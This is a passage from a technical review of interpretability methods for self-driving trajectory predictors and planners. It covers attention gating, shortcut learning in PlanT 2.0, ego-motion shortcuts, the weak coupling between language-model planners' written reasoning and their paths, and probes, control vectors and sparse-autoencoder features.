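| CRiTIC, 4% of links open | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 0.039 m (9.9%) |

The paper's claim of up to 54% more robustness is based on the drop from 21.5% to 9.9%. But the version with 4% of links was 15% less accurate than MTR on the original scenes and still less accurate after the removals. The researchers acknowledge that a model that ignored all neighbours would be perfectly robust in this test, and they describe a trade-off between robustness and the number of open links. On the standard Waymo benchmark, CRiTIC was about as accurate as MTR, so gating does not always reduce accuracy.

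The gates agree only moderately with human judgement. Ranking road users by gate value gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.373, where 1 is a perfect match with the labels. A random ranking would score about 0.13 if 13% of road users were causal, as in the full set of labels. The gates therefore share some information with the labels, but much of it might be distance, since causal road users were much closer to the car on average. The paper does not compare the gates with a ranking by distance.

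### What a closed gate guarantees

A closed gate in CRiTIC stops information from passing directly from one road user to another in the gated layers, but the first road user can still affect the second's forecast in other ways.

Because the encoder has six layers, information about a cyclist can reach the car through a third road user, such as the bus in the earlier example, if the links from cyclist to bus and from bus to car are both open. Removing a road user can also change the gates of others, because the causal discovery network uses information about everyone in the scene to set them. The paper describes gates only in the encoder. MTR's original decoder also attends to the encoded road users, and if CRiTIC kept that step without gates, it would provide another direct route.

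A test of whether a closed gate means no influence would delete every road user with no chain of open gates to the target and measure how far the predicted path moves. Any change in the path would come from the gate-setting network or from ungated routes through the model. The published test instead deletes road users that people considered non-causal, some of whom may have had open gates, so it measures only robustness to their removal.

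### Training on a measure of influence

Research on image recognition suggests that supervision can make explanations more faithful as well as more plausible. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to concentrate their heat maps on the pictured object, using its outline as the target. The loss they added is the average heat outside the outline minus the average heat inside it. On photographs of pets, the heat maps overlapped with the animals by 67% to 80%, compared with 5% or less when another model's estimates replaced the outlines.

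Hundal and colleagues point out that matching human judgement doesn't guarantee faithfulness, so they also removed and inserted pixels to see whether the highlighted regions affected the classification. By this measure, faithfulness improved by more than 35% compared with earlier supervision.

The result may not apply to attention weights. Hundal and colleagues use "attention" to mean heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which calculates them from how strongly the output responds to features in each part of the image. Their loss therefore acts on a measure of the output's sensitivity, whereas attention weights do not measure that sensitivity.

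Researchers could train a trajectory predictor with a similar loss on how much its predicted path changes when a neighbouring road user is moved or removed. This would penalise reliance on the wrong road user, regardless of which layer carried the information. The researchers would still need to know which road users should matter, and the Waymo labels could provide this only for the self-driving car.

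## Shortcuts that can look like understanding

A model can react to the right object for the wrong reason. For example, a planner may swerve around a construction site because the site blocks its lane, or because it learned to swerve whenever a site appears. On an ordinary road, both rules produce the same path, both make the site influential in a removal test, and both could come with a high attention weight on it. Researchers call a rule like the second one a shortcut, because it gives the right answer in the training data but is unreliable elsewhere. To tell the two rules apart, an experimenter needs a scene in which they lead to different paths. Most researchers who have built such scenes worked with planners.

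### A construction site in the wrong lane

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared the attention scores of the planner PlanT 2.0 with the effects of removing objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues had designed PlanT 2.0 partly so that they could edit its input, a list of boxes. They can move an obstacle just by changing its coordinates. In the CARLA simulator, a construction site has a warning sign followed by traffic cones, and PlanT 2.0 normally plans a path around it.

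The researchers altered one such scene in three ways. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, the planned path still swerved as if the planner's own lane were blocked. The path also swerved when they moved the site to the right, next to the road. When they deleted the cones but left the warning sign, the planner did not react. PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned a fixed manoeuvre that cones trigger wherever they stand.

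This could result from the training data. PlanT 2.0's input includes static objects only if they belong to construction scenarios, and CARLA places them with little variety. If cones in the training scenes nearly always block the lane, a network that compares their position with the lane and a network that only detects them make the same predictions. They therefore have the same training loss, so training does not favour the comparison, which is harder to learn.

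PlanT 2.0 imitates a rule-based expert that changes lanes the same way every time, which makes the data even more uniform. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the vehicle unusually close to an obstacle, the planner did not make its lane change steeper, and the planned path ran into the obstacle. They conclude that the planner had largely memorised the expert's paths.

The planner's benchmark score does not reveal these shortcuts. On Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 and its expert 97.0. The routes contain the same kinds of scenario as the training data, so the shortcuts work there too.

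An attention map centred on the construction site would be partly correct, because the cones do change the path. But a reader would probably infer that the planner had detected an obstruction in its lane, which the first two alterations contradict. If the map also highlighted the warning sign, it would also be misleading about what influences the path. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not plot attention for these scenes, so it is unknown whether the weights changed when the site moved.

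### Braking before a parked car moves

Another of PlanT 2.0's responses looks even more like a judgement about intention. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of PlanT 2.0's vehicle, and the model starts to slow down before the car moves. The input represents the parked car as a stationary box, with no sign that the driver is about to leave.

Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that the network could instead have made the forecast by learning to associate the arrangement of parked cars with braking, without estimating what any driver intends. The arrangement is unique to this scenario, so the network can recognise it. The planned positions also reach two seconds ahead, so training examples from just before the car pulls out already contain the expert's braking.

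In one test scene, the planner's vehicle was placed progressively closer to the parked car. Its planned speed fell as the distance shrank, until about 6 metres. Below that, the planner returned to its regular 36 km/h, although the parked car had not pulled out. In full runs this causes collisions. The simulator decides when the parked car pulls out based on the approaching vehicle's speed, so braking early delays it. The planner's vehicle then ends up closer to the parked car than in any training example, and accelerates.

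This alteration shows that the apparent anticipation fails outside a familiar range of distances, but it doesn't show that the arrangement of the parked cars is the cue. Rearranging the other parked cars without moving the one that pulls out would test that directly.

The researchers isolated one cue, the angle of the planner's own vehicle, more clearly in scenes where oncoming traffic prevents the planner from passing an obstacle. They rotated the vehicle and left the traffic unchanged. In all four scenes, the planned speed jumped to a normal driving speed at a rotation of about 10 to 15 degrees. The expert in the training data turns out of its lane only when the road is clear, so a vehicle at an angle nearly always had a clear road ahead. A planner that waits and then sets off may therefore seem to judge the gap in the traffic when it is relying partly on its own angle.

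### A layer of named concepts in a real car

Shortcuts are harder to find in a physical car, where engineers can't edit the scene as freely. To address this problem, researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional changed the planner so that the planned path depends on concepts that people can read. They published their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature* in September 2026.

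MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how CW-Net modifies an ordinary planner. The first part of the planner turns camera and laser-scanner data into a summary of the surroundings. CW-Net adds a classifier that translates this summary into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner then has to use these concepts to calculate the path, while a display shows them to the driver. The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million labelled scenes. They also trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding it would not make the driving worse. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports that CW-Net's driving ability differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

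Tomov, a co-author of the study, writes that the final part acts only on these concepts. If so, information can't bypass them as it can bypass an attention weight. The concepts also have names from the start, whereas the sparse features that Motzkus and colleagues found in Wayformer needed labels afterwards.

However, the guarantee covers only the step from concept to path. A concept can be active when nothing in the street corresponds to it, and the display doesn't show what activated it. The guarantee also applies only to the planner with CW-Net installed, so the concepts explain the original planner only to the extent that the two planners work alike.

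In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers ruled this out by removing the cone, after which the car stopped again. According to Tomov, the display showed that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle ahead, which he attributes to its training data. Setting the stopped-vehicle concept to zero and seeing whether the car drives on would test this explanation, but neither Tomov nor MIT News describes such a test.

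In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. CW-Net's output indicated that the planner was not reacting to the cyclist, although the safety driver had assumed it was. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and an emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it came too close. MIT News also writes that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the vehicle did detect the cyclist but that the planner did not base its decisions on this. Both could be true if a separate part of the vehicle detected the cyclist.

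Testing the whole car with the cyclist removed would have supported the driver's mistake. The emergency brake would not have engaged and the car would have kept going, so the cyclist would have appeared to influence the planner. Comparing the planner's own path with and without the cyclist would have avoided this error.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations help people. On the test track, the explanations helped a safety driver predict what the car would do in surprising situations, and the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. In a larger online study, non-experts watched simulations of real scenes from Las Vegas, and the explanations significantly improved their predictions of the car's behaviour. Akula and Zhu had found no comparable benefit from showing people attention weights, although their tasks were different. Better predictions show that an explanation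 is useful, but they are only indirect evidence that it is faithful, because any display that reliably appeared before the car stopped would help people predict stops.

### Driving by speedometer

A vehicle's own motion provides a simpler shortcut. Many camera-based planners are scored in open loop, which means comparing the planned path with the one a human driver took, without letting the planner drive. An earlier model, AD-MLP, achieved top scores on the nuScenes dataset using only the vehicle's current motion and past path. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues removed the past path from the inputs because a human driver had produced it. Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the vehicle's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command such as "turn left", with no information about the road or anyone on it.

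The table compares it with UniAD and VAD, two camera-based planners. The errors and rates are averages over the first 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The last column shows how often the planned path hits the edge of the road.

| Planner | Path error | Collisions | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
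| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP did about as well as the best camera-based planners on the two usual measures. It was worse at staying on the road, which those measures don't cover. The shortcut is easy in this dataset because the vehicle drives straight ahead in 73.9% of it.

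This doesn't prove that UniAD and VAD use the same shortcut, so Li and colleagues altered VAD's inputs. Replacing every camera image with a blank one raised its path error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed in its input raised the error to 3.19 metres, and setting the speed to zero raised it to 6.16. Halving the speed caused about half as much error as setting it to zero, as one would expect if the planner mainly extends the car's current motion.

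The speed test is weak evidence on its own, since any planner should plan a shorter path at a lower speed. The result with blank images is stronger evidence. But with blank images, collisions also rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and kerb collisions from 2.47% to 3.71%, so the cameras still seem to matter to VAD in a minority of scenes that hardly affect the average path error.

An attention map from such a planner might highlight a pedestrian in a camera image even though the planner would plan nearly the same path without the image. Trajectory predictors can take an equivalent shortcut because they receive the target's past positions, and the 2021 models that Makansi and colleagues tested relied almost entirely on those positions.

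### Written reasons that the path doesn't follow

Some newer planners are built on language models and write out their reasoning before giving a path. A sentence like "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" is a more explicit explanation than an attention map, but it raises the same doubt about whether the path depends on it. Song, Huai and colleagues tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (October 2025). They trained planners on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, with reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which had seen the path the human driver then took.

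The researchers trained separate copies of the planner with different inputs. They report open-loop and closed-loop scores, both out of 100. The closed-loop scores come from a simulator where the planner drives while other traffic replays its recorded movements.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, own motion and route, with reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same inputs, without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
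| No cameras and no reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| With cameras and reasoning, but no past motion | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| With cameras and reasoning, but no own motion or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Neither learning to write reasons nor having camera input helped the planner. A planner can therefore do well without them, but one that has them may still use them.

Song and colleagues measured how much attention one model, after further training by reinforcement learning, gave to each type of input while it wrote the path. In the final layer, 27% went to the text about its own motion and route, 19% to its written reasoning and less than 2% to the images. They describe attention as a correlational link, which is appropriate because these figures alone fit several explanations. In the middle layers, the reasoning received more attention (21%) than the text about motion and route (18%), so a reader could easily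 have concluded that the path followed from the reasoning. The low weight on images doesn't establish that they had little influence on the path, because the reasoning tokens attended to the images and could have passed the information on, as the bus token did with the cyclist in the earlier example.

The interventions are more informative. In the version trained without reinforcement learning, the researchers replaced the driving decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. When they replaced the images with those of a contradictory scene, the score was 92.3.

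Changes to the vehicle's stated motion had a large effect. The researchers added a false sideways speed, a tenth of the forward speed, to the input of the version whose attention they had measured. The endpoint of the path moved by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false sideways motion would have carried the vehicle. They also mirrored the vehicle's past track, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre changed sides too, but the written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction in every output they inspected.

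The experimenters partly caused the contradiction, because no planner could satisfy both a false track and a true image. Still, the planner's path did not match its written reasoning, which could not have happened if the path followed from that reasoning.

A score can stay the same while individual paths change, and any edit to a model's written reasoning may disturb the model, whatever the edit means. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, which tested four other driving models. They measured how far each path moved after an edit that changed the meaning, such as turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", and subtracted how far it moved after a paraphrase. If the path moved 0.5 metres after the change of meaning and 0.4 metres after the paraphrase, only 0.1 metres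 would be due to the meaning. For comparison, they also blanked each model's cameras. Changes of meaning moved the paths little compared with blank cameras, so these models appear to depend much more on what the cameras show than on their written reasoning.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that driving models that were better at answering questions about causes did not plan more accurate paths when the researchers changed the premise of a scene. The comparison includes only ten models, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a moderate one.

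### How to test a rival explanation

These experiments suggest a way to test an explanation of why a model made a forecast. A researcher first names the most plausible rival explanation, then finds a feature that would affect the forecast differently under each explanation, changes only that feature, and compares the model's outputs before and after.

In the earlier scene, a predictor forecasts that a car will slow down as a cyclist rolls towards the same crossing. The predictor may have recognised that the cyclist is about to cross, or it may be responding to the car having already begun to brake. To test this, an experimenter can keep the cyclist and replace the car's last second of motion with a constant speed. If the predictor no longer forecasts slowing, the car's own motion explains the original forecast. If it still forecasts slowing, it may do so for any object near a car's path.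 The experimenter can check this by making the cyclist ride away from the crossing, at the same speed and from the same starting place.

The size of the change needs two reference points. One is the effect of an edit that should not matter, such as moving a parked van by 10 centimetres, which serves the same purpose as Manalu and colleagues' paraphrase. The other is the effect of removing every neighbour, which provides a scale like their blank cameras. If the forecast moves by 0.2 metres when the van shifts, 1.7 metres when the cyclist turns away and 2.0 metres when all the neighbours disappear, the cyclist's direction accounts for most of the neighbours' effect on the forecast.

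It is hard to alter only one feature. Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from camera images, and had to discard edits that left traces, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail-lights. If a recorded track is edited so that a cyclist no longer approaches, the car may still be reacting to the cyclist's original approach. Choosing moments before the car has reacted avoids this contradiction.

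The alteration also has to match the claim being tested. Chembu and colleagues call a road user dormant if they don't affect the vehicle now but could with a single movement, like a pedestrian standing beside a crosswalk. Even an excellent planner should keep the same path when that pedestrian is removed. To test whether the planner would respond to the pedestrian, an experimenter has to make them step into the road.

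Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. PlanT 2.0 swerved for a construction site in the opposite lane, which showed that it doesn't swerve only when its own lane is blocked. Driving straight on would have ruled out the rule "swerve whenever a site appears", but the planner might still have relied on some other regularity in the training scenes that nobody had thought to alter.

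## Looking for intentions in hidden states

Altering a scene shows how a model's output depends on its input, but not what information the model's hidden states contain. If the model estimates what a driver or cyclist intends to do, that estimate must be somewhere in those states, and some researchers now look for it there.

Several predictors have a part with "intention" in its name. In the two examples below, the word refers to a place on the road or the shape of a track.

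### Intention as an endpoint

Many of the most accurate predictors on the Waymo benchmark build on the Motion Transformer (MTR). Ullrich, McMaster and Graichen (2024), in *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions*, describe how its "intention queries" work. Before training, a method called K-means sorts recorded paths into groups according to where they ended, and the centre of each group becomes an intention point. The network turns the points into queries:

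Q = MLP(PE(I))

I holds the two coordinates of each point, PE (positional encoding) expands them into a longer vector, and MLP is a small network. Each query uses attention to collect information about road users and the map, and the model outputs one path and one probability for each query. The next layer searches around the end of that path, so the final forecast can end some distance from the original point.

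MTR has 64 points each for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Every car in every scene gets the same 64, so the points contain no information about a particular driver. The probabilities depend on the scene, but they are forecasts of where the car will be in 8 seconds, which can differ from what its driver intends. A driver who waits 8 seconds for a gap to turn left ends up in the same place as one who has parked. Two drivers who plan to go straight on, one at 30 km/h and one at 50 km/h, end up 67 and 111 metres away and may match different points.

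In *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction*, Demmler, Hartung and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the points for vehicles, because many of these points fall where a car could not realistically go. They identified each car's lane and traced every position the car could legally reach within 8 seconds, allowing for speeds up to 15 mph above the limit. They then used K-means to reduce these positions to 64 "dynamic" points. They also built a version that combines dynamic and fixed points. The table gives the minFDE for vehicles, in metres, at three forecast lengths.

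| Intention points | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.610 | 1.324 | 2.633 |
| Dynamic | 0.658 | 1.375 | 2.566 |
| Mixed | 0.613 | 1.318 | 2.547 |

The new points helped mainly at 8 seconds, and by less than 4%. Averaged over the three forecast lengths, the purely dynamic version's minADE for vehicles was 0.780 metres, higher than the original's 0.754. Cyclists' minFDE fell by 7%, although their points had not changed. Demmler and colleagues attribute this to the network that all three types of road user share, but chance differences between training runs could also contribute.

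The improvement comes from knowledge of the road. Two drivers in the same position in the same lane get the same dynamic points even if one plans to turn and the other doesn't. The points also leave out some of the cases where a driver's intention would be most useful to know. In Demmler and colleagues' examples, the dynamic version missed an illegal U-turn, a turn into an unmapped car park and a car that cut across several lanes into oncoming traffic. The mixed version predicted all three because it still had some fixed points away from the legal routes.

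### Intention as the shape of a track

*INTENT* (Tang and Ma, 2025) defines intention in psychological terms, as a road user's "subjective tendency to take a specific action or to reach a specific location". To train their predictor, Tang and Ma computed intention labels from recorded motion.

Their rule first rotates each track so that tracks in different directions can be compared. It labels a track "static" if the average speed is almost zero, "straight" if the road user moves forward with little sideways spread, and "left" or "right" if the sideways position and the heading both keep changing in the same direction. Irregular tracks get no label. The rule uses the complete track, including the part the model must later predict. For the pedestrian recordings, this is 3.2 seconds of observed motion and 4.8 seconds of future motion. In testing, the network has to estimate the label from the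 observed part alone.

An INTENT label is therefore a rough description of the path, and estimating it means making a rough forecast. In Tang and Ma's opening illustration, a pedestrian who intends to walk straight ahead steps around a parked car. A rule based on sideways movement might label this track "left" or "right", or reject it as irregular.

Tang and Ma consider four classes too rigid for real intentions, so they add a second training step. This step pulls together the hidden states of some tracks from different classes, such as "straight" and "left", and pushes apart those of tracks from very different classes, such as "straight" and "static". The predictor then runs four small networks, one for each class, and averages their outputs, weighted by the estimated probability of each class.

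This approach predicts paths well. On ETH-UCY, INTENT's single forecast had an average error of 0.48 metres, compared with 0.50 for the next-best model. Removing both intention-related training steps gave the worst results in most cases. INTENT receives no information about neighbours, so its result agrees with Makansi and colleagues' finding that such information adds little on these recordings.

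Tang and Ma also show that tracks bend more sharply as the estimated probability of "left" or "right" rises, and conclude that four classes can model intentions to some extent. But the labels came from how the tracks bend, so this shows only that the network learned the labelling rule.

### Recovering motion with a linear probe

Researchers can use a probe to get some evidence of what a trained network has encoded, because they can't tell from labels and component names. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property, such as speed, from the network's hidden states. If the probe succeeds on new scenes, the hidden states contain information about that property.

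Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, applied probes to three predictors: Wayformer, HPTR and RedMotion. They used Waymo data, with 1.1 seconds of past motion, and Argoverse 2 data, with 5 seconds. They sorted the motion into classes for four properties:

- Direction is left or right if the heading changes by more than 15 degrees in total, and otherwise straight, with a separate class for road users who are stationary.
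- Speed is low below 25 km/h, moderate up to 50 km/h and high above that, with a separate class for moving backwards.
- Acceleration depends on how far the road user travelled compared with how far it would have gone at its initial speed. More than 10% further counts as accelerating, and more than 10% less as decelerating.
- Type distinguishes vehicles from other road users, such as pedestrians.

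Each hidden state in these models is a list of 128 numbers. For every class, a linear probe multiplies the 128 numbers by learned weights and adds up the results, then chooses the class with the highest total. Researchers prefer such a simple classifier because a more powerful one might compute the property from information that the network had encoded much less directly. Taş and Wagner trained the probes alongside the predictors but prevented the probes from affecting the predictors' training.

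In RedMotion, trained on Waymo data, the probe classified speed with 94.5% accuracy and direction with accuracy that reached 80% early in training. Always choosing the most common class would give about 62% for speed and 49% for direction, so the probes clearly recover information from the hidden states. In a version trained on Argoverse 2 with the same track lengths, accuracy for speed was only 75.3%.

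But all three predictors receive past positions, orientation, speed and acceleration as input, so it would be surprising if a list of 128 numbers no longer contained the speed. "Turning right" similarly describes a change of heading that has already happened, so a driver who has decided to turn but is still travelling straight belongs to the class "straight".

The location of the probes limits the result further. In the version of RedMotion that Taş and Wagner tested, the probed part of the network processes only the target's own motion, before the model adds the map and the neighbours, so its hidden states can't contain an estimate of whether a driver will give way to a cyclist unless the driver's track reveals it.

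### Changing the forecast with a control vector

A successful probe also does not show whether the forecast depends on the information. Taş and Wagner tested this by using what they call control vectors to change the hidden states while the model ran. Their method for speed has four steps.

1. Collect hidden states from fast-moving and slow-moving road users.
2. Subtract the slow states from the fast ones.
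3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the main direction in a set of vectors, to summarise the differences as one vector v.
4. Replace each hidden state h with h + τv, where τ sets the strength and direction of the change.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries and v is (2, 1). A state of (2, 2) becomes (3, 2.5) when τ is 0.5 and (1, 1.5) when τ is −0.5. If v represents speed and the decoder uses it, the forecast speed should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

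In one Waymo scene where the model predicted a right turn, the speed vector slowed the predicted car down or sped it up, depending on the vector's sign. When the car sped up, the model also predicted a different route that still followed the lanes. Between 50% slower and 50% faster, the change in predicted speed was almost proportional to τ, with a correlation of 0.988. Speed information in these hidden states therefore influences the forecast, which the probe could not have established.

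Taş and Wagner then computed the differences between sparse autoencoders' lists of features, instead of between the original states, and converted the result back into a control vector. This raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.993. It also made the scale more convenient, since a τ of −50 now slowed the forecast by roughly 50%.

The angles between the control vectors don't support the suggestion that sparse autoencoders capture more distinct features, because two randomly chosen directions in a 128-dimensional space are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

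| Pair of control vectors | Angle without autoencoder | Angle with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 11.5° | 9.5° |
| Speed and type (pedestrian to vehicle) | 10.9° | 7.8° |
| Acceleration and type | 6.8° | 7.0° |

The vectors for speed, acceleration and type point in nearly the same direction. The acceleration vector is 6.8 degrees from the type vector, which is supposed to turn a pedestrian into a vehicle, so adding either one has almost the same effect. Taş and Wagner expected the vectors to be similar because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But the similarity means that an expected change in the forecast doesn't confirm a vector's label. All three may mostly represent faster motion, and the autoencoder hardly separated them.

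The direction vector was well separated from the other three, at more than 120 degrees, but its effect was harder to interpret. In the published example, a car is turning left. Adding the vector towards "left" made the predicted car accelerate, and a strong vector towards "right" made it stand still. Taş and Wagner suggest that the vector towards "right" cancelled out the left turn in the car's past, so that the car seemed not to have moved. If so, the vector altered the network's record of past motion. The example gives no evidence that it altered a plan to turn.

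In a more practical test, they halved the speed of the recorded future paths without changing the past, to imitate a region with more cautious drivers. RedMotion's minADE on these paths was 3.27 metres, and it fell to 1.17 with the speed vector at a τ of −50. The vector evidently gives good control over speed, although the researchers chose its strength to match a change they had made themselves. Stretching the ordinary forecasts over twice the time would correct for the same change more simply, and would be a useful comparison.

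### A feature can be active without being used

Two studies from 2026 examined hidden states in end-to-end planners, which turn camera images into a path for their own vehicle. Both used sparse autoencoders to find features, then changed those features to see how this affected the plan.

In *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026), Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has separate outputs for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other aspects of driving. They inserted an autoencoder just before the scoring step and selected a version with 256 features, of which at most 64 could be active for any candidate path. They named each feature by looking at the scenes that activated it most strongly.

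A feature's activation is how strongly it is present, and its attribution is how much it contributes to the score of the chosen path. In one scene, the two measures gave clearly different rankings. A feature associated with yellow markings at left turns was highly active, probably because the road allowed a left turn. But its attribution for the chosen path, which went straight on, was negative. Activation alone might have suggested that the planner was preparing to turn left.

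To measure influence on each output, the researchers replaced one feature at a time with its average value over the dataset:

influence of feature i on output h = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

Here z is the list of features and f_h is output h of the planner. Several features that activate when a car is ahead affected every output, including the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner learned this because a car close in front often means there is a junction or a red light. This would be a shortcut, like the ones researchers found in PlanT 2.0 by altering scenes. The planner also used these features sensibly, since they influenced the collision scores more when the candidate path would have hit the car ahead.

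In the last experiment, the researchers set three features to zero in every scene. They chose one because it lowered several scores and the other two because they were closely related to it. Higher is better for all values in the table.

| Measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
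| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The overall score also exceeded the original planner's 0.524, so the three features clearly affect its driving. It is much less clear what they represent, since the researchers chose them for their effects and did not name them. Much of the improvement could come from slower driving, because a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. Zeroing three randomly chosen features would show how unusual the improvement is, and selecting the features on one set of scenes and testing them on another would guard against a lucky choice.

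### A route the planner already knew

In the second study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (October 2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues built a planner that uses a front camera, the car's own motion over the last 4 seconds, and a route instruction to go straight, left or right. The planner combines these inputs in a single hidden state, from which it generates 50 candidate paths. The researchers trained an autoencoder on this state and grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes.

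This produced four groups. One was most active when the car drove straight ahead slowly, one when it drove straight ahead fast, one when it turned left, and one when it turned right. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the "route intent" with 98.3% accuracy, although the grouping had not used any labels.

But the planner had received the route intent as an input, so the grouping reflects an instruction that the network carried forward. It is not evidence about whether a model can infer an intention.

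The hidden state might simply repeat its inputs, so Gagvani and colleagues measured how much each input mattered. They ran the model on 9,000 camera images, each with three routes and two histories of the car's own motion. The image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about 33% of the variation in the features, and route and own motion accounted for the other 67%. These shares depend on which routes and histories the researchers chose, but they confirm that the features also contain visual information.

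The researchers edited camera images while keeping the route and the vehicle's own motion fixed, to find out which features respond to the visual input. For example, they turned green lights red or added stop signs and pedestrians. In one scene, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. They then increased the activation of individual features and measured how much more the planner braked.

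If a feature that responds to a red light also helps to stop the car, raising it should increase braking. The direct effect of raising a feature matched the response to the edited image in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the sizes of the two effects was 0.172, so one accounted for about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as consistently positive but moderate. A label based on a feature's strong response to a red light is therefore very weak evidence that the feature makes the car brake.

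For each of 270 features, they also compared its ordinary association with the planned path and its effect on the path when they raised it. A feature might be active whenever the path curves, for instance, without causing the curve.

| Property of the planned path | Features where both effects had the same sign | Correlation between the two effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.686 |
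| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.289 |

A feature's association with curvature correctly predicted the direction of its effect on curvature less than half the time. Even the feature that most reliably increased braking belonged to the group for fast, straight driving. Someone naming it after the scenes in which it was most active would probably not have called it a braking feature.

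Some of this mismatch may come from the intervention. The researchers increased each feature's activation in the 64 scenes where it was already most active, which may have produced hidden states that the planner never reaches in ordinary driving. Lowering the activations as well would be a useful check because it would keep more of the changed states within the usual range.

The study also provides evidence that a planner can fail to use information in its hidden state. The researchers left the planner unchanged and trained a small extra network to correct its scores for the 50 candidate paths. This network reduced the average error of the chosen path by 2.74% when given the original hidden state and by 3.44% when given the autoencoder's features. The hidden state therefore contained information about the best path that the planner's scoring step had not fully used. A probe could have found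 that information too, and a reader might then have assumed that the planner relied on it.

### From motion to intention

The experiments above give good evidence that hidden states contain information about motion and that some of it affects the output. The left-turn feature that Motzkus and colleagues found in Wayformer is evidence of the same kind. When a car has already begun to turn, the input includes its heading and rate of turning, so a probe could label the hidden state "turning left" with high accuracy even if the network had no estimate of where the driver wants to go.

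To test for intention, researchers would need scenes in which past motion doesn't reveal what a road user intends. Suppose a simulated car and cyclist approach the same crossing. In one scene the cyclist has a give-way sign, and in the other the car does. Each has the same past track in both scenes, and the predictor's input ends before either reacts. The cyclist plans to stop in the first scene and to ride on in the second.

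Any classifier given only the tracks would be right half the time. If a probe on the cyclist's hidden state does much better on new pairs of scenes, the state contains information about priority that isn't visible in the cyclist's motion. That information might be only a record of the sign. To rule this out, researchers could train the probe on scenes with signs and test it on scenes where a traffic light controls who goes first. If the probe still works, the network has probably encoded something common to both kinds of scene, such as a prediction that the cyclist will stop.

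An expectation that the cyclist will stop is still a forecast. Distinguishing it from an intention requires cases where road users have different goals but move the same way in the short term. For example, two cars could wait at the same position in queues that won't move for 8 seconds, one in a left-turn lane and the other in a lane for going straight on. The correct forecast for both is that they stay still. If a probe could tell them apart from the model's hidden states, and also worked when something other than lane markings revealed the goal, it would have found more than the predicted path. A predictor might well fail this test, because training rewards only accuracy over those 8 seconds, which does little to make the network retain information about what happens afterwards.

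Researchers also need to check the probe with control labels, which are arbitrary labels unrelated to the property of interest. For example, they could randomly label each junction A or B, train the same kind of probe on these labels, and test it with new traffic at the same junctions. If it identifies the arbitrary labels 85% of the time and the right of way 90% of the time, the probe may mostly be recognising junctions. If the figures are 52% and 90%, that explanation is much less likely. Motzkus and Bernhard took a related precaution when choosing their autoencoder, lowering its rating if a classifier could tell from the features which recording a scene came from.

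The last step is an intervention in which the researcher adds the direction that separates "will give way" from "will ride on" to the cyclist's hidden state. The forecast should change from stopping at the crossing to riding through it, and the model should also predict that the car will slow down to let the cyclist pass. Adding a random vector of the same length should not have these effects.

The comparison also needs to include the speed vector, because Taş and Wagner's results show how easily one direction can be mistaken for another. Adding a vector for lower speed would slow the cyclist anywhere, while adding one that represents giving way should have much less effect on an empty road with no crossing.

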